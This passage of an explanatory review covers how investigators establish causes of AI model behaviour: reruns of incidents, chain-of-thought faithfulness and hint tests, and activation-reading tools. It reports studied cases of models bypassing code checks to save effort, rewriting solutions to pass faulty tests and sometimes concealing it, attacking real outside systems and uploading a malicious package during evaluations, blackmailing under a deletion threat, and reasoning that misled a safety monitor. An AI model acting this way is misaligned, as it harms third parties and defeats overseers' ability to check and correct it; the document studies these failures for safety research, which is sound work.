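Relying on the model's own account would have given investigators a different picture. When it had to justify its edits, the model cited protecting investors in every whistleblowing run and ethics in 84% of them, but removing the ethical problem had a much larger effect than removing the risk to investors.

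### Laziness or disobedience

*Model Incrimination* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same family, had to add an automatic check to a software library. The check would stop anyone from saving a change while the code contained certain errors. The library was already full of these errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. The model was supposed to fix the errors first, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead, and its reasoning often included complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work.

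If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less to fix. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate fell steadily. They also asked the model about the same situation in the third person. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that the errors could stay, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real tendency to choose less effortful options.

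The researchers separately tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut, so they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut. The model did not choose the narrow review more often when it had taken the shortcut.

This is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected it was being tested or failed to see how the choice of review could help it. It may also have been willing to disobey but not to cover it up. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports this pattern in a later model, Kimi K3, on coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the correct solution. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test, but in 70 of those 83 it openly explained the conflict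 and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never mentioned the problem, so a search for concealment would have caught it but missed most of Kimi K3's cheating.

How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would expose a guilty model. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is knowingly disobeying. The test would expose such a model 40% of the time and would never implicate an innocent one. If the test finds nothing, the probability of guilt is still

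(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 13%.

It would fall to about 2% with a test that exposes 90% of guilty models. Nobody knows what percentage the review test exposes. Investigators could estimate this by trying the test on models deliberately trained to deceive, which the researchers propose as a next step.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic had to explain several unplanned incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

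Anthropic first treated these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had kept writing that the internet was a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It had also found a fourth incident, which it has studied less closely. For the first three, its researchers had by then rerun the models from chosen points in the original transcripts with the evidence edited, interrupted the transcripts to question the models, and examined the models' activations. The reruns suggest that the models did similar things for different reasons.

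Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two had nearly the same name and it could reach the company from the test network. When investigators added further evidence that the company was real, the model still kept engaging with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% when nothing had changed. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in almost all of those reruns the model only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's false belief that it had permission therefore seems to have been a cause, although the model had hardly tried to check that belief.

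An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped when the company name was made up. The name affected the model's behaviour, but the model might easily have carried on, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. The model had lost access to its intended target by accident and had no way to give up. When Anthropic offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target.

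Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. If the model did this because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Giving it such evidence just before it committed to the plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

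The model could recognise evidence that came from real systems. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model in the incident had clearly done so for only 1%. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Analysis of its activations gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not express. Anthropic found no sign that it had goals beyond the task or tried to hide its actions.

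These differences affect the remedy. A clear statement of what is off limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. For Mythos 5, a reminder of the limits worked 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The effect fades too quickly for operators to rely on it. Anthropic is therefore training newer models on impossible tasks in which they earn a reward only by accepting failure. It did not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but thinks that leaving out some such exercises probably contributed.

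A wrong explanation can also defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning. The monitor had apparently accepted the claim that everything was simulated, much as Anthropic's staff had in July.

Anthropic calls this kind of recklessness misalignment, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes an earlier Claude model's excessive drive to complete its user's task in a list of ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. Anthropic counts that model's behaviour as a milder form of what Mythos 5 did. The two groups broadly agree about the cause but disagree about whether it makes the behaviour benign. The list was meant to show that benign explanations are common, so it can't be used to estimate how common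 they are.

The reruns started partway through a transcript, so a model may have continued an attack simply because the transcript already contained one. Anthropic therefore also built simulated versions of the scenario and ran models through them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But in every harmful run the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Nobody can responsibly repeat the experiment on the real internet, so it is hard to know how the newer models would behave there.

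Checking whether a model mentions a test gives investigators only partial evidence of whether suspecting one affected its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle about as often in runs where it mentioned a possible test as in runs where it didn't. But that comparison is only correlational, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. To find out whether the suspicion matters, investigators would have to vary how realistic the situation looks.

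Anthropic also has an interest in how people judge its models. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation.

Most deployers would struggle to do even a small version of this work. To rerun an incident, they need the complete transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used outside websites or databases, these may have changed since, and the investigator may have to use another model to simulate their responses. A company that keeps only the agent's final answers can't rerun the incident.

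## Do a model's stated reasons tell you the cause?

Anthropic misjudged the July incidents at first because it relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Deployers do the same whenever they ask a model to explain itself, which takes less work than any experiment. Suppose the travel company asks its assistant why it promised a customer a refund, and the assistant replies that the airline had cancelled the flight.

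This reason is plausible, meaning a reader would find it convincing. It is faithful only if the cancellation influenced the promise. The company can check by sending the same message without the cancellation. If the assistant promises a refund just as often, the cancellation made no difference and the explanation was wrong.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes first, and the model generates its answer from both the prompt and the chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore be one cause of the answer and still leave out others. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give a different answer and explanation each time it runs on the same prompt, so a single explanation is weak evidence about what caused the answer.

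### Planting a hint

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the model reports it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

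The switch is evidence that the hint mattered, whatever the model wrote. Models also switch by chance, so researchers estimate how many switches would have happened anyway and correct for them.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the example questions so that the right answers formed a pattern. Models followed these cues without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can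 still omit what caused the answer.

If a model mentions only 25% of the hints that sway its answers, a reader learns very little when its reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints sway 20% of the model's answers, and it never mentions a hint that had no effect. When its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint swayed the answer falls only from 20% to 16%.

Young tested the six hints on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training predicted the rate better than the model's size did. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that shows its staff only the final answers therefore hides most of the acknowledgements from them.

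The rates also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### The hint test on newer models

In its reports on several later Claude models, Anthropic described hint tests as no longer informative because the models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (CoT stands for chain of thought). It tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some hints, though they followed wrong hints less often than correct ones.

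All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of about 34 percentage points. This is partly because models sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second attempt, which looks like following a correct hint without admitting it. When Redwood dropped the questions where this could happen, the gap was still 19 points. A correct hint may also lead the model to a sound argument, which it then gives instead of mentioning the hint. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds outside such tests, deployers will learn least about what influenced a model when its answers look right.

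Newer models are not always more open about using hints. GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong hints more than most models. OpenAI shows users only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. In Redwood's tests, the model followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported. It also acknowledged them much more often, according to Redwood's judge, Claude Opus 4.8. When Redwood used the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the acknowledgement rate was close to Anthropic's.

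One disagreement between the judges shows how hard the scoring is. R1 worked through a contract law question at length and chose option B. It also wrote that the question's metadata gave B as the answer and that its answer should match. Claude 3 Opus scored this as an honest report of the hint's influence. Opus 4.8 did not, on the grounds that the legal argument would have led to B anyway. But the test includes only questions on which the model chose a different option without the hint, so Opus 4.8 was wrong about what R1 would have done, unless R1 switched by chance.

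*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests overstate how unfaithful reasoning is. The objection has some merit, because the tests check for one omission, and a chain of thought that leaves out the professor's opinion may describe every other influence correctly. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that a model might leave it out because most sentences in a chain of thought help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not. But the omission is just as much of a problem for a deployer who needs to know about that influence, whatever the reason for it.

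### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second reverses the first, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them.

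Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but no single rule supports both. In other cases models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

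Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o mini had 13.49% unfaithful pairs, DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% contradiction rate is compatible with its poor result on hints. The hint test includes only cases where a hint swayed the answer, whereas the contradiction rate is measured over all pairs. A model can also avoid contradictions by answering consistently for reasons it never mentions.

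The lean towards "no" may not have come before the argument. Reversing a question may make the model recall different facts and so reach a different conclusion. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, but that evidence is correlational. Deployers can still use the basic check without settling this point. If a model recommends supplier A over supplier B, they can ask the question the other way round in a new conversation.

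### Does a sentence in the reasoning matter?

The sentences in a chain of thought that most reliably accompany an answer may have no influence on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that screened CVs. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already led to the rejection.

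One way to test whether a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its behaviour is to delete or replace the sentence, then let the model continue. But a handwritten replacement may not fit the model's train of thought, and the model may ignore or correct it. In tests on blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

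They therefore prefer resampling, which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had used in *Thought Anchors*. The researcher keeps everything before the sentence, has the model continue from there 100 times, and selects the runs in which the new sentence means something different. The sentence's importance is the difference between the answers with and without it:

importance = Σ over answers a of p(a without the sentence) × log[p(a without the sentence) / p(a with the sentence)]

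This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If there are only two possible outcomes and removing the sentence changes the rate of blackmail from 50% to 53%, the divergence is about 0.002.

A model may also repeat the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the whole chain of thought, and counted how many attempts this took. They tested four models in the blackmail scenario described earlier. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned what to do, such as writing to the executive about his affair, were more important.

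The resampling is evidence against the idea that the models blackmailed people because they wrote about survival, which an investigator who read only the transcripts could easily have concluded. It does not rule out self-preservation as a motive. The threat of deletion was still in the prompt after the sentence about survival was removed, and it could have led to blackmail by a route that the model didn't put into words. The threat would then be a confounder that caused both the sentence and the blackmail. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect unstated motives.

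The method can find effects where they exist, as Aditya and Gerson found with R1's sentences about its earlier copy.

### How an unmentioned cause works

Resampling can also show how a hint affects an answer when the reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a small reasoning model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without acknowledging it. They copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the sentences.

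The more of the text they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. So the reasoning helped to produce the answer and was not just an excuse for a decision the model had already made, but the hint had biased many small steps in it. For instance, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Someone who checks the reasoning for a false statement may therefore not find one.

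In hiring, a model's stated reason can be a real cause of a rejection and still depend on the candidate's name. Macar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B assess CVs that were identical except for the name. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified made a rejection more likely, but the name affected which remarks the model made. Differences in the remarks accounted statistically for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men.

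### Can a model say what would have changed its answer?

A rejected applicant or a doctor may want a counterfactual from the model itself. For example, a doctor might ask what would have made a patient low-risk and get the answer "a blood pressure of 110".

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such replies on three simple prediction tasks. One task was to predict whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran each of seven models on every possible combination of values, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse a prediction.

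When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' suggestions usually worked but changed far more than necessary. To get a house above the threshold, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. That would work, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether one more bathroom would be enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On an income prediction task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

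Unstable predictions don't explain this. For one model, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91.4% of the suggestions that had failed still failed with every wording. Another model never tried to predict its own answer in 30 samples of its reasoning, and often treated the question as being about another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer barely helped.

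In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite a maths problem so that their own answer would become a chosen number. One version of Llama, given a target of 25, wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22 and then answered it with 26. The rewrites generally succeeded much more often when the earlier conversation was still visible. Another version of Llama hit the target 61% of the time with the conversation visible and 13% without it. A deployer who checks a model's counterfactual in the same chat may therefore be testing whether the model can repeat what it said earlier.

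A later paper is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions about, for example, a patient's risk of heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question in which one or two details had changed, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

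gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Both results can hold because the tasks differ. Naming the smallest change that would reverse a model's answer requires the exact location of the threshold. An explanation can improve predictions even if it identifies only which factors matter and in which direction. A model may correctly report that blood pressure raised its risk estimate but be unable to identify whether a reading of 128 or 118 would have changed the answer. The two papers also tested different models, so some of the difference may reflect progress.

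Most of the gain is available without self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less for the other families. An outsider's sensible guess therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is some evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't.

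Averages also hide some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and said it would avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. A company that wrote the stated principle into its policy would have misdescribed the model's behaviour.

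### Training models to report causes

Developers can train models to give more faithful reasons. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by Hase and Potts (2026) starts with a planted hint. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's real influence, and the researchers train it on the new version.

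One question was whether it was wrong for someone to eat the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they thought it was fine. Before training, the model agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. A reader could now see that the model was deferring to the user, though training had not made it any less deferential.

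For hints, a score that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained models on more ordinary changes, such as asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. For these changes, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning.

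Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and scored them differently, so the difference between 35 points and 2 does not show what happens when a trained model moves from hints to ordinary questions. But they also found that training in one setting did not help in the other. Even among hints, training helped little when the hint argued against an option instead of for one. A supplier's good result on a hint test is therefore weak evidence about the explanations its model will give a deployer's customers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports broader improvement from training on more varied edits.

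In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their internals, including which activations affect which others and which words of the input influenced the output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could do this for new cases. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But the examples came from existing methods of analysing models, so a model trained this way is likely to learn those methods' mistakes too.

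### Using a stated reason

The travel company should treat its assistant's explanation as a hypothesis to test. The employee can ask for the reason several times, since the answer may vary between runs, and then remove each detail the assistant cites from the customer's message, one at a time. She should collect new answers in fresh conversations and compare how often the assistant promises a refund, as she did for the line about happy customers. She should test that line too, even if the assistant never mentions it. If refund promises become rarer when she removes the mention of the cancelled flight, the explanation has helped her find a cause she might have missed. If they don't, she has paid for a few hundred answers and can stop rewriting the company's rules on cancelled flights.

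## Does finding a concept inside a model show that the model uses it?

The travel company could test its assistant's stated reason without looking inside the model. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can also examine the model's activations. Suppose such a company suspects that its assistant promises refunds when customers sound angry, and a researcher finds that the activations differ between angry and calm messages. That difference could be real without affecting whether the assistant promises a refund.

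### Four ways to read activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. To build one for anger, a researcher labels 2,000 messages as angry or calm, runs the model on each and records the activations at one layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the probe classifies new messages correctly, the activations contain information about anger.

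A probe can find only the concepts someone chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. Another model usually describes each pattern in words, such as "complaints about delays", based on the texts in which the pattern is most active.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as whether the customer seems angry. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations without needing a question. One of its two language models turns activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activations accurate, so the text has to carry information.

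These descriptions can be wrong, even though they read like reports of what the model is thinking. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) recounts that they contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims rarer. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring words is more reliable than one that appears once.

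### What the probe learned by itself

A probe can succeed because of what it learns in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The activations for "dog" are enough to identify the word, so a flexible probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun.

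To measure this, they invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might always have tag 17. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random tags, and a probe can learn them only by memorising. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but also 92.8% of the random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the first could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

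*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. The objection is fair, and it means that the test detects only one shortcut, memorisation, so a researcher who suspects a different one needs another control.

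Researchers still build such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether copying activations from a point in a chain of thought into another run would lead to the right answer. Copying worked more often from early points than from late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on the same activations, with the labels shuffled within each position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

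### Information that is present but idle

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the activations of one such model 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing.

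Much of this information came from the models' initial word representations, which were learned earlier from other text. When a model started with random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A refund assistant could likewise carry information about anger because that information was useful somewhere in the model's original training.

A researcher can test whether a model uses some information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, which it had done with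 about 94% accuracy before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
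| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was deleted. Without detailed parts of speech, it could hardly predict words at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase results are enough to show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information it finds.

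Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical role is important for predicting words, but the table supports this conclusion less well. Removing grammatical role required deleting 738 directions, nearly all of those in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

The phrase results are also limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random deletion did. They also removed the information only from BERT's last layer, and suggest that the model may use it in earlier layers.

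A sparse autoencoder's patterns can mislead in the same way. Munigety gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some patterns responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to the others. Removing one of these patterns weakened the model's preference for that name, but with 15 removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. The patterns most specific to one name tended to have the smallest effects. This is one small experiment on an old model, but it is a good reason not to judge a pattern's importance by how neatly it matches a concept.

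### Explanations from untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 50 of every 1,000 volumes by chance.

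In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers reproduced the mistake with a neural network. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many measures of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, as it would have for the salmon.

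A correction does not solve the whole problem, because a probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. The words in a review contain a lot of information about its sentiment, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it. The probe's success was real, but it was not evidence of anything BERT had learned.

The researchers therefore propose comparing a trained network with copies of it that have random weights. If a probe does as well on k of B random copies as on the trained network, then

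p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If none of 100 copies does as well, p is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

They tried it on three tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. The word representations that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training had therefore added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

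These results show that guessing is the wrong comparison for a claim about what a model has learned. They don't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and its lead over the random copies did grow in its later layers. Other claims need other comparisons, such as training a probe on shuffled labels to measure how well it can do by fitting noise. The researchers also want anyone who publishes an explanation to report its uncertainty and the rival explanations that remain, except in exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

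If a probe reads a concept better from the trained network than from every random copy, this shows only that training made the concept easier to read from the activations. The researchers consider it a mistake to report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful patterns in random networks, so the problem is not limited to probes.

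### Finding real causes to test the tools against

A fair test of activation-reading tools needs behaviours whose causes somebody has already established. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them, and published the results in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
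2. **Screen.** Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge, also an AI model, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, usually treating "max" as the upper limit.

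When the agent changed only the names of the two parameters, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in just 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, the rate was 57%. Renaming only "max" gave a rate of about 17%, and renaming only "min" gave about 7%, so the error depended mainly on the two names appearing together. The agent also ruled out some other explanations. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, and the rate was still 73% when a comment explained what the parameters really did.

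A full investigation costs one or two dollars and requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, not on the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

The researchers turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out claims in between so that chance variation would rarely put a claim in the wrong group. The false claims were not easy to spot, because each came from a hypothesis the agent had thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, effects that did not recur in a second test, or edits that changed several things at once.

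### Tools against the transcript

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one activation-reading tool up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment. The table shows each predictor's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked true claims above false ones, for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

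| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool made any predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini considerably less accurate. Opus was about 73% accurate with the transcript alone. Judging by the answers that changed, its accuracy fell by about one percentage point with the activation oracle and two points with each of the other tools.

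The researchers tried several ways to get a better result, but none worked. They allowed more uses of each tool, showed the predictor more of the output, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. They also tested a second model, Qwen3-8B, and repeated the comparison on all 4,433 Gemma claims without the quality filters.

The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". This lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims and raised it from 74% to 81% on false ones.

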